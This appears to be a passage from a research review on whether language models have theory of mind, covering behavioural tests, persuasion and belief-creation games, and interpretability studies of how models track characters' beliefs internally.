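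| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

The two rows for Claude are the most useful comparison because they show the same model with reasoning on and off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. de Haan and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the model already had the ability but did not use it reliably. They think training to reason mainly helps models find answers they could already produce and does not create a new kind of theory of mind.

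The experiment supports the claim that these models usually handle changes that davinci-003 failed on, but with only one story and two questions per change, it is too small to estimate a precise failure rate. GPT-5 and the others were also no longer the leading models by late 2026, and neither of these 2026 studies tested a model released that year.

The shared failures are debatable too. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu then comes back into the room. The researchers expected models to realise that he would see the flower on the suitcase, and they suggest that the models failed because the task requires picturing the scene. Ullman's version says that John looks around the room, but this one doesn't say that Adu does. It ends by saying that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could reasonably take the question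 to be about what Adu expects as he walks in. The team did not give its stories to people, so nobody knows how many would also answer "chest".

Larger tests show a different weakness. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of moved-object stories scored separately for false and true beliefs. The last column is the sum of the two scores minus 100. If every wrong answer names the other of two places, this is how many percentage points more often the model treats a character as mistaken when the character is mistaken than when the character is right.

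| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not trained to reason | 38.5% | 80.5% | 19 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 36 |
| OpenAI o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 46 |
| OpenAI o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 28 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 36.5 |

By this measure, the four reasoning models distinguished the two situations better than GPT-4o did. But OpenAI's reasoning models labeled characters as mistaken far too often, much like the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did when the sentence used the word "thinks". o1-preview would have gotten a perfect score on a test with only false-belief stories.

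Reasoning also helped some models answer consistently. In FANToM, a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers all the relevant questions correctly. On the strictest score, GPT-4o passed 11% of conversations, DeepSeek R1 38% and o1-preview 44%. Two versions of o3-mini passed only 2% and a third passed none, so training to reason did not guarantee an improvement.

### What robust answers rule out

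Each correct answer to a changed story rules out a particular shortcut. A model that always answers from the label will fail when Sam can't read. One that says every character will look in the old location will fail the question about Mark. A model that passes both must use more of the story than either rule does, but it may still rely on a larger collection of rules.

For this reason, Ullman doubted that a long list of variations would settle the matter. With enough examples, a model without a general method might still learn to handle almost every kind of story researchers think of. De Haan and colleagues used new wording, which makes it unlikely that a model had memorised their particular stories. But the model could still have learned the type of change from Ullman's paper and later tests, which describe the changes in detail.

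Failures also need checking before they count against theory of mind. People should be able to pass the same version, the model should get the facts of the story right, and the error should persist when researchers reword the question. The transparent-container test does not clearly meet the first condition, because people had trouble with it too, according to Pi and colleagues. Many of GPT-4o's errors on the computer-built stories concerned plain facts, so they did not meet the second. GPT-4's faux pas errors did not persist when researchers reworded the question.

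These difficulties help explain why the results have not settled the dispute. Ullman later described the evidence as mixed, and Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that researchers still disagree despite the growing number of tests. Davinci-003's failures are good evidence that its success depended heavily on familiar stories. Later models did better, so there is less reason to extend that conclusion to them, but even a model that passed every variation could be doing so in more than one way.

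## Whether passing the tests shows a theory of mind

Suppose a model answered every version of the story about John, Mark and the cat correctly. Researchers would still disagree about whether it had a theory of mind, because they use the term for at least three things:

- **Human-like answers.** The model gives the answers people would give about what characters believe and do.
- **A causal model of minds.** One set of principles connects what characters perceive, believe and want with what they do. It works in both directions. If John thinks the cat is in the basket, he will look there, and if he walks straight to the box, someone has probably told him about the move.
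- **Using that causal model with others.** Someone who wants John to look in the box works out that he must first learn about the move, and phones him.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the second ability causal theory of mind and the third planning theory of mind. It contrasts both with associative theory of mind, which only links cues to behaviour. Someone could use the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" to predict correctly where John will look, without attributing any belief to him.

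### Kosinski's dilemma

Kosinski argued from his results that psychologists must either credit the models that pass false-belief tasks with theory of mind or doubt that the tasks measure it. Doubting the tasks would also mean doubting the decades of research on children that relied on them.

Ullman rejects this choice. A test can be valid for people because researchers already know roughly how people solve it. They don't know this about a language model, so the same score is weaker evidence. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, illustrate this with the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead and shows the child a mirror. A child who touches their own forehead rather than the reflection is thought to recognise themselves. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would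 show neither that it recognises itself nor that the test is invalid for children.

The robot example shows that one can trust the test for children without concluding that every machine that passes has a theory of mind. Language models may still pass in a less trivial way than the robot does. The engineer built the robot for this one test, whereas some open models trained only to predict text adjusted their answers to what a character had seen.

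### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu and colleagues think researchers disagree largely because they are asking different questions. Suppose a person sees an action A and infers a mental state M by some mental process f, while a model arrives at M′ by a process f′:

person: f(A) = M

model: f′(A) = M′

Some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it uses the same method. In Ullman's multiplication example, a machine that had memorised small products would match people's answers to those questions but not their method. Researchers who disagree about whether a model has theory of mind can therefore both be right, because they are often answering different questions. Most claims that models have it are based on matching answers, while most claims that they lack it are based on changed stories, which researchers use to find out whether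 the method is the same.

Hu and colleagues prefer to ask whether a model performs the same computation as people, partly because nobody could test every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. But psychologists disagree about what that computation is, so it is hard to say exactly what a model would have to match. Some think people have a theory of how mental states cause actions and use it to work backwards from actions to mental states. Others think people imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or infer mental states directly from visible cues.

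Tests of behaviour can also mislead. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model could correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. Kosinski's reversed stories guard against this shortcut, since a model that gave the same answer to both versions would get one of them wrong.

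Ullman feared that the developer of a commercial model would add failed test questions to its later training, and this problem is harder to rule out. Hu and colleagues call it "training away" and recommend testing open models, whose weights stay fixed.

### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

The evidence that models match human answers is good, and it goes beyond stories about one mistaken character. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested chains of mental states. "I think that you believe that she knows" contains three, so they call it third-order. They wrote seven short stories and 140 statements about them, half about mental states and half about plain facts, and asked models and people whether each statement was true. These are the scores on the statements about mental states:

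| Order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

Street and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 outperforms adults at the sixth order, but the difference was not significant in their own statistical test. GPT-4 gave 52 correct answers out of 56 and adults gave 46, and the 56 come from only 14 statements, each presented in four ways. At the fifth order, adults did significantly better than GPT-4.

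The "people" column reports the score of a majority vote, not that of a typical adult. The team collected 29,259 responses, one per participant, and counted a statement as answered correctly if most of the people who saw it were right. A majority vote is usually more accurate than the average voter when most voters are more likely to be right than wrong. GPT-4 may therefore have outperformed many individual participants without outperforming their majority vote.

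In their 2024 preprint, Street and colleagues wrote that the best models had "developed a generalised capacity for ToM". They dropped this claim from the abstract of the published version, where they suggest only that the models' linguistic abilities may support more complex inferences. The experiment supports the narrower claim. Its true-or-false questions test whether a model reaches the expected answer, and the team did not study how GPT-4 reached its answers.

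### Do a model's predictions and explanations fit together?

A causal model of minds should explain behaviour as well as predict it. In the Strange Stories test, test-takers explain why a character said or did something, such as making a sarcastic remark or bluffing, and a good answer has to cite the character's mental states. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports that GPT-4 scored higher than humans on this test, which is evidence of causal understanding. But a model could learn to write such explanations from the many examples in human writing, without using the same principles when it predicts what people will do.

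In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's predictions and explanations are consistent with each other. They required it to combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, to apply the same principles in situations that differ only on the surface, and to infer mental states that agree with its own predictions of action. They did not require it to reason as people do.

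In their first puzzle, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the real contents, what Jason believes they are and which fruit he likes, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open. Nine combinations of beliefs about the containers, three sets of likes and dislikes (Jason never dislikes both fruits) and nine combinations of real contents make 243 prompts.

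Jason should open the nearby box unless he expects to find only fruit he dislikes there and something he likes in the basket. If he likes both fruits, he never needs to cross the room to the basket. If he dislikes oranges, he should cross in two of the nine belief combinations, those in which he thinks the box has only oranges and the basket has apples or both fruits. If he dislikes apples, he should also cross in two. He should therefore cross in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so a program that always answers "box" would be right 85% of the time.

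Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a full program that takes account of beliefs, desires and costs, and with simpler programs that leave out one or more of these. GPT-4o's answers matched the full program's most closely, and it did better than a rule that always answers "box". Judged on this puzzle alone, GPT-4o would appear to have something like a human theory of mind.

The second puzzle has the same structure. A visitor to a film festival can see one film that starts in 5 minutes or another that starts in 90, and each lasts two hours. Action and romance films replace the apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. GPT-4o still agreed most with the full program, but less closely than on the first puzzle. The team then checked whether GPT-4o's answers to one puzzle predicted its answers to the matching cases in the other. If it used a single theory for both, the correlations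 should be close to 1.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the puzzles |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| The beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| The desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

Only GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs carried over well from one puzzle to the other. But the puzzles are less equivalent than the test requires. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action scenes of an action-romance film. A reader with an excellent theory of mind might therefore answer some matching cases differently. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with programs, so their results don't show how closely people's answers to the two puzzles would agree. The differences between the puzzles may explain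 part of the gap, although a correlation of 0.18 for desires is very low.

The team's last test compared GPT-4o's predictions and inferences within each puzzle. Bayes' rule gives the inferences that should follow from a model's own predictions:

P(desires | action, beliefs) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires)

Suppose Jason thinks the box has only oranges and the basket only apples. A language model predicts that he will cross the room with a probability of 0.9 if he dislikes oranges, and 0.1 if he likes both fruits or dislikes apples. If the three possibilities are equally likely beforehand and Jason does cross, the model should give a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 82%, that he dislikes oranges. If it instead answers that he probably likes both, its prediction and its explanation do not come from the same causal model.

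GPT-4o's inferences fell short of the near-perfect agreement that the researchers expected. The model also failed a more lenient check of whether, given the beliefs and desires it had inferred, it would predict the action they were supposed to explain. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but a failure to reach near-perfect agreement can't show that, particularly without human scores for comparison.

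These results are evidence that the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first, lacked a consistent causal model. The researchers expect similar results from other models, though they tested none, and they say future models might develop a theory of mind. GPT-4o was long out of date by late 2026, and its failures are weak evidence about models trained to reason.

### Persuading someone you have to ask

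*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which a model must influence someone rather than just answer questions about a story. A persuader wants a target to choose proposal A over proposals B and C. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and can't lie. The target doesn't know four of them and initially prefers C. It would switch to A if it learned two particular facts, but to B if it learned all four.

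The target is a bot that always chooses the best proposal according to its values and the information it has. It reports both truthfully, but only if the persuader asks. In the easier version of the game, the persuader can see both from the start.

Disclosing facts at random rarely works, because two facts are needed, two others spoil the result and five make no difference. After n random disclosures, with repeats allowed, the probability of success is:

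P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the probability of then disclosing both useful ones. Their product is highest at six disclosures, at only 7.5%.

When OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview could see the target's knowledge and values, it won 78% of games, compared with 22% for people. When persuaders had to ask about these, people won 29% of games, while o1-preview's win rate was 11 percentage points lower and not significantly better than a 10% chance level. The model tended to disclose facts too soon, with an average of 2.3 in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people.

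Moore and colleagues take this as evidence that people have a causal model of other minds and language models do not. However, people did no better when shown what the target knew and valued, although this information should have helped anyone with such a model. The researchers suspect that many participants struggled with the instructions.

A small follow-up also suggests that o1-preview could use the target's answers but usually failed to ask for them. A hint that it might want to ask questions did not help, but when the format made it choose on every turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80% of 20 games. Knowing when to ask is arguably part of planning theory of mind, so the failure to ask still counts against o1-preview on that definition, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can't connect beliefs and desires with choices.

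### Persuasion without planning

In 2026 Moore and colleagues repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, and added human targets. In one experiment the targets played a role with assigned values, and in another they had their own. These are the shares of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal:

| Target | Could the persuader see what the target knew and valued? | Human persuaders | o3 |
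|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | No | 29% | 6% |
| Bot | Yes | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | No | 34% | 51% |
| Person with assigned values | Yes | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | No | 37% | 43% |
| Person with their own values | Yes | 54% | 94% |

o3 was far worse than people at persuading the bot when it had to ask questions, but at least as good at persuading human targets. Its leads over human persuaders in the "No" rows were not statistically significant. The samples were small, with only 18 games behind the 94%. The researchers also had to exclude many games because the targets' initial choices did not match their assigned or stated values.

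With human targets who had assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game when it couldn't see what they knew and valued. Moore and colleagues calculated that its disclosures in those games would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. The figure was the same for human persuaders, so neither o3 nor the humans were winning through the carefully planned disclosures that the bot requires. Human targets volunteered information and could respond to rhetoric. When two proposals seemed equally good, the bot kept its first choice, but a person might switch as a favour to the persuader.

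Successfully persuading people is therefore poor evidence of planning theory of mind, even when the persuader is human. The failure against the bot is better evidence about planning, but Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it could also come from limited working memory, difficulty planning over several steps, or being poorly suited to such an unhelpful conversation partner.

### Creating a belief by moving people and objects

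Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, used a test with no conversation. They gave models a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. The model can do this by putting both characters in the break room, sending Liam out, and then moving Ava. If it moves Ava first, Liam will see her leave. Some goals involved beliefs about other characters' beliefs, and some combined up to three basic goals, all of which had to be met at the end.

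The team also turned each task into a story that ended in the desired situation, and asked the model about it. This allows a direct comparison between recognising beliefs and producing them. The following figures, calculated from the published counts, are for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
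| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions but achieved only about a third of the goals, so a good score on stories does not guarantee the ability to act on beliefs. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It achieved the goal in 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed, possibly because it could choose a simpler sequence of events when acting than the one in the story.

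GPT-5 was the only model that outperformed the 40 human participants, who used a click-and-drag display and had first passed two simple tasks. This is the best evidence in these studies that a language model can use beliefs to plan. It shows that o3's failure to question the bot does not extend to every planning task or every model. But unlike the task o3 failed, this one did not require the models to discover anyone's hidden values, because Slater and colleagues told them which beliefs to create and the characters obeyed every instruction.

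Slater and colleagues also report that GPT-5's success varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, than people's did. They suggest that models may rely more on associations between words than on one general ability. On the false-belief tasks, the variance of GPT-5's success rate across the five settings was 0.0017, compared with 0.0005 for people. This is weak evidence, because chance alone could produce a variance of about 0.0018 with 88 tasks per setting and a success rate of 80%.

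The experiment also does not show how GPT-5 found its solutions. It might have worked out what each character would see and believe, or it might have learned a procedure such as "show, send out, move". The same doubt applies to the games in which Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed people, because a player can sometimes predict an opponent's next move from a pattern in earlier moves, without considering what the opponent believes.

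### Simpler explanations, as in research on animals

Researchers who study animals have dealt with this problem for decades. A chimpanzee that avoids food a rival can see may understand what the rival sees, or may have learned to avoid food in certain positions. Morgan's Canon, named after the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, is the principle of explaining behaviour by "lower" abilities instead of "higher" ones where possible. Pang and colleagues suggest a similar approach to language models in their letter about Kosinski's study, although they concede that the canon may lack justification and warn against ignoring associative learning.

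Pang and colleagues think developers have probably trained newer models to solve theory-of-mind tasks, because scores rose so suddenly. That is weak evidence, since Kosinski's rule that all 16 answers must be correct makes gradual improvement look abrupt. They also make a testable prediction that a model trained on false-belief tasks should wrongly attribute false beliefs to characters in stories that resemble those tasks, for instance when a character can see what is inside a transparent container. This idea comes from an experiment with goggles that tested whether chimpanzees use their own experience to infer what a competitor can see.

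OpenAI's reasoning models treat characters as mistaken too often, which fits the prediction. This does not prove that OpenAI trained them on such tasks, because models can also learn to associate "thinks" with mistaken beliefs from ordinary text.

Pang and colleagues therefore ask for several kinds of evidence, and for tasks whose whole pattern is unfamiliar, not just the names and objects. Muchovej and colleagues' film puzzle and Slater and colleagues' task of creating beliefs are steps in that direction. Neither rules out learned associations, but a model would need a wider range of them to succeed at both.

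A simpler explanation of a model's answers does not necessarily rule out a theory of mind. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common arguments against attributing mental states to language models: that they fail on altered tasks, and that there are other explanations of how they produce their answers. It concludes that both arguments count strongly against the boldest claims, but neither rules out every attribution of mental states. Street and colleagues similarly argue that a process unlike the human one could still count as a cognitive ability if it were general and robust enough. By that standard, GPT-4o's failure to carry its inferences about desires from fruit to films is a more serious objection than the fact that it works differently from a person.

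## How models keep track of beliefs internally

A model's answers to false-belief questions often don't show how it arrived at them. Researchers have therefore tried to find out what open models compute between the story and the answer by reading and changing their activations.

### Units that respond to false beliefs

The earliest of these studies adapted a method from brain research. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) had recorded single cells in the human dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, and found neurons that encode information about other people's beliefs. In *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023) gave stories similar to those in the human study to versions of Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2. In the false-belief version of one story, Ned sees an apple on a tree and leaves before the wind blows it to the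 ground. In the true-belief version, his belief matches reality. Both versions end with the same question, and the team compared activations only on the words of that question, so any difference had to come from the preceding story.

Of the 212 human neurons, 49 (23%) responded differently to true and false beliefs. In models with at least 12 billion parameters, an average of 3.9% of units did so in the layer with the highest share of such units, compared with 0.6% in models with up to 7 billion. A classifier that used a whole layer of Falcon-40B distinguished true-belief from false-belief stories with 81% accuracy. When the words of the stories were shuffled, average accuracy across the models fell to 55%, close to chance.

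These units distinguish a false belief from a true one, but the team did not test whether they encode what Ned believes (the tree or the ground). They might respond to any story in which something has gone out of date, or to a phrase like "is unaware". The models also used the information poorly, if at all. None answered more than 69% of the false-belief questions correctly, and the average was 52%. The team did not change any activations, so the study is evidence only of correlation and decoding.

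### Separating a character's view from the truth

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for the content of a belief. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The story is followed by a statement about the pitcher, which can be true in reality, true according to Noor, both or neither:

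| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | True in reality? | True according to Noor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Yes | oat milk | no | no |
| No | almond milk | yes | no |
| No | oat milk | no | yes |

The team trained two linear probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, one for each of the last two columns. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true in reality. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

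Noor's view is harder to decode because it depends on both whether she saw the swap and which milk the statement names. Either fact alone gives the right answer only half the time. A linear probe can't decode her view by adding up separate signals for the two facts, so those heads must already contain some combination of them. However, a large network can produce such combinations without using them.

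To test whether the model uses its internal representations of beliefs, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations of some attention heads towards the pattern for a claim that the character believes but that is actually false. They tried many settings to choose how many heads to shift and by how much.

| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | Both versions of a story right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 33% | 95% | 31% |
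| Mistral-7B, steered | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unchanged | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Steering along random directions had little effect, so the directions being tested do influence the answers. In Mistral, steering nearly doubled the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly. In DeepSeek that share hardly changed, which suggests that steering mostly made the model more likely to treat characters as mistaken. Steering Mistral only along the direction for the character's view did not help, although a probe could read that view from the attention heads.

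These representations vary greatly in quality. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, probed Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Probes recovered characters' beliefs more accurately from larger models, and fine-tuning on instructions or human feedback made an even bigger difference. Accuracy also changed when the team added ten random tokens to the prompt, an irrelevant second statement, or even information that should have helped, such as the character's initial belief. The probes had up to 16,385 parameters, enough to memorise a good deal, but much smaller probes recovered most of the accuracy, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. The published version, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, also used control tasks to rule out other explanations.

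Researchers disagree about where in a model to look for beliefs. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, concluded that information about mental states is mainly in the early layers. They took activations from a model that had read a negotiation, inserted them into another copy of the model and asked the copy what the negotiators believed and wanted. The copy answered best when given activations from early layers. But those activations still contain much of the dialogue's wording, so the copy may have inferred the beliefs itself. The method can therefore show which layers contain the information needed for an answer without showing where the first model infers a belief.

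### Looking up who put what where

Altering a model's parameters can show which ones it needs for a task. According to Steele and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that altering sparse patterns of parameters makes models worse at theory-of-mind tasks. This alone doesn't explain what the parameters do, because models might need them to follow any story.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used patching to work out the steps. Their stories have two characters, two objects and two contents. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The team's account of Llama-3-70B-Instruct goes like this:

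1. The model marks each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee are "second".
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the drink.
3. The question brings the marks for Carla and the cup to the final position. Attention matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and brings back the drink's mark, "second".
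4. Another attention step, between layers 52 and 56, uses this mark to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. One of their experiments gives particularly good evidence for the order marks. They wrote a second story with the characters in reverse order and with new drinks, so that the correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the model's activations at the final position from this story into its run on the original. When they copied a layer after 56, the model answered "tea", but when they copied a layer between 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the activations from those layers must have carried the mark "first" and not yet the word "tea".

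None of these four steps is specific to beliefs, since a model could use them all to answer what Carla put in the cup. The model uses an additional lookback to take account of what a character can see. The team studied it by adding sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Patching this sentence from a story with the opposite visibility changed the answer only up to layer 23, and patching the question changed it only after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to patch both to change the answer, as expected if the model was matching a mark stored at the sentence with a copy at the question.

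The team ran each experiment on 80 stories that the model answered correctly, and got supporting results from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The stories mostly test ignorance, because a character who misses an event has no belief about it, so the expected answer is "unknown". But the team also reports finding the mechanism on BigToM, the set of stories that includes Noor's.

### One slot for the value and separate switches

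Steele and colleagues studied how a model distinguishes a belief from reality when a prompt includes both, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for small sets of directions in the activations that control the model's answer, and found two kinds in models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families.

One kind holds the colour. Directions trained to change answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of their usual effect. The model therefore doesn't seem to store beliefs separately from facts about reality.

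The other kind, at the end of the question, determines which colour the model reports. The researchers took these directions from a prompt about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, such as a green hat. They inserted them into a question about the cup that the model would normally answer with "red". The answer became "blue" every time, never "green", so the inserted activations had made the model answer from the belief without carrying over the hat's colour. Another set of directions switched answers from belief to reality, and using either set in place of the other produced at most 28% of the effect. When the team removed the belief directions from OLMo-2, its accuracy about beliefs fell from 96% to zero.

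A probe alone would have suggested a different account. In one Qwen model, a probe identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour word belonged to the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the directions that controlled the colour of the answer did not depend on that information. As with BERT's verbs, the probe found information in a place where the model did not use it to choose its answer.

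Anna's belief is stated outright in these prompts. In others, the model had to infer a character's belief from which painter she saw, and changing who she saw changed the answer in 99% of cases. But the researchers have not located the part of the network that makes this inference, and their prompts come from a few short templates.

### A signal that something is out of date

Sahin and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models in which Prakash and colleagues had found lookbacks. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Once she is out of sight, Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find it. In a second version of the story, Alice watches Bob move the truck.

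The researchers sometimes reversed the truck's route to separate whether Alice's belief is out of date from which street is the answer, since the two usually change together. For each pair of prompts, they copied the output of one attention head at the final position from the source prompt into the target prompt.

| What differs | Source | Target | Predicted effect on the target's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
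| Whether the belief is outdated | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | Juniper to Elm, Alice sees it (answer: Elm) | towards Juniper |
| The answer | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses it (answer: Juniper) | towards Elm |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | Elm to Juniper, Alice sees it (answer: Juniper) | towards Elm |

The top row is the most informative. Both prompts have the answer "Elm", so a head that carries only the answer should have no effect. A head that carries the fact that her information is out of date should shift the answer to the target prompt towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in that prompt. As with the beer in Prakash and colleagues' experiment, this result could not come from either prompt's correct answer.

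Each head's score is the change in the logit difference between the predicted answer and the target's correct answer. Two groups of heads had high scores, with only five heads in both. The heads that responded to outdated beliefs, which the team calls divergence heads, were mainly in layers 29 to 35. The retrieval heads, which carried the answer, were mainly in layers 36 to 46.

If the two groups do separate jobs, their effects should add up when both things change:

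score when both differ ≈ score when only the belief's status differs + score when only the answer differs

Across all 1,920 heads, the sum correlated at 0.98 with the measured scores, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for its two parts alone. The addition isn't exact, because the best fit multiplies the answer scores by only 0.79. Shuffling the heads within each layer removed most of the agreement, so the agreement doesn't come just from which layers the heads are in.

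For the story about Alice, the evidence suggests these steps:

1. The model reads both street names, and information about each remains available at its own position.
2. At the final position, the divergence heads signal that what Alice knows is out of date.
3. The retrieval heads attend more to "Elm Avenue" than to "Juniper Lane" and raise the logit of "Elm".
4. If Alice watches the move, the signal changes, the retrieval heads attend more to "Juniper Lane", and the model answers "Juniper".

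The link between the signal and the retrieval heads is the least certain part. To test it, the team added four times the average difference between false-belief and true-belief activations just before 26 of the retrieval heads. On true-belief stories, these heads attended more to the old location, and the model named it 31% of the time. Subtracting the difference on false-belief stories also redirected attention, but accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about as much as with a random direction. The logits moved by an average of 13.5 towards the other location, so the model's original preference must usually have been larger than that. Restoring the retrieval heads' original queries undid 58% of the logit shift on true-belief stories but only 21% on false-belief ones, so attention to the two locations is only part of how the signal affects the answer.

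### Outdated photographs and copied lists

Sahin and colleagues then replaced Alice's belief with a photograph. Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it, and the question is where the photograph shows the truck. Deborah Zaitchik had used photographs in a similar way in a 1990 study of preschool children. The photograph, like Alice's belief, represents an earlier state of the world. A model has to report that state instead of the current one, but it doesn't have to attribute a thought to anyone. If the model used different heads for the two tasks, that would be evidence of machinery specialised for beliefs.

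The other control replaces the story with a few lines of Python. A program creates a list called `a`. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy, so `b` keeps its old contents when `a` changes. The command `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too. With the copy, `b` is like Alice's belief when she misses the move, and with the second name, it is like her belief when she sees it.

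Largely the same divergence heads mattered in all three tasks. With negative scores set to zero, the heads' scores correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. The retrieval heads were also general, as their scores closely matched those from stories that involved no belief or photograph, only a question about where something was.

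Shared heads could still carry a different signal in each task, so the researchers extracted a direction from each task and used it to steer 22 divergence heads in the others. These are the average shifts on belief prompts towards the location that would be correct if Alice's belief had the opposite status, compared with a random direction:

| Task that supplied the direction | Shift in logits |
|---|---|
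| Photographs | 23.2 |
| Beliefs | 20.9 |
| Code | 15.6 |

The photograph direction changed the model's preferences about Alice slightly more than the belief direction did. The directions transferred less well to the other tasks. On photograph prompts, the belief direction had 68% of the effect of the photograph direction, and the code direction had 23%. On code prompts, the other two directions had less than 40% of the effect of the code direction. The heads seem to share a signal across tasks, but much of what they carry may be specific to each task.

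In the stories, the outdated location always comes first in the text, so a divergence head might just signal "choose the one mentioned first". The code prompts let the team vary positions separately. The heads' outputs followed whether the program had made a copy much more closely than where the item was in the list. Patching the heads still worked when the correct answer was at the same position in both prompts, so a signal based only on absolute position is unlikely.

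The evidence comes mainly from one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The team repeated the belief and photograph patching on Gemma-2-27B-it and again found two groups of heads with additive effects, but it ran the steering experiments only on Qwen. Both models date from 2024. All the stories came from three templates, about a food truck, a change of hair colour and a library book, and the code came from one basic template.

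### A comparison with the human brain

Psychologists have used outdated photographs to look for brain areas specialised in thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging evidence that the right temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain, responds much more to false beliefs than to the same content in photographs, maps or signs. Researchers usually interpret this as evidence that people have machinery specialised for mental states. Some have questioned this, and one study examined whether the photograph comparison tests theory of mind or working memory.

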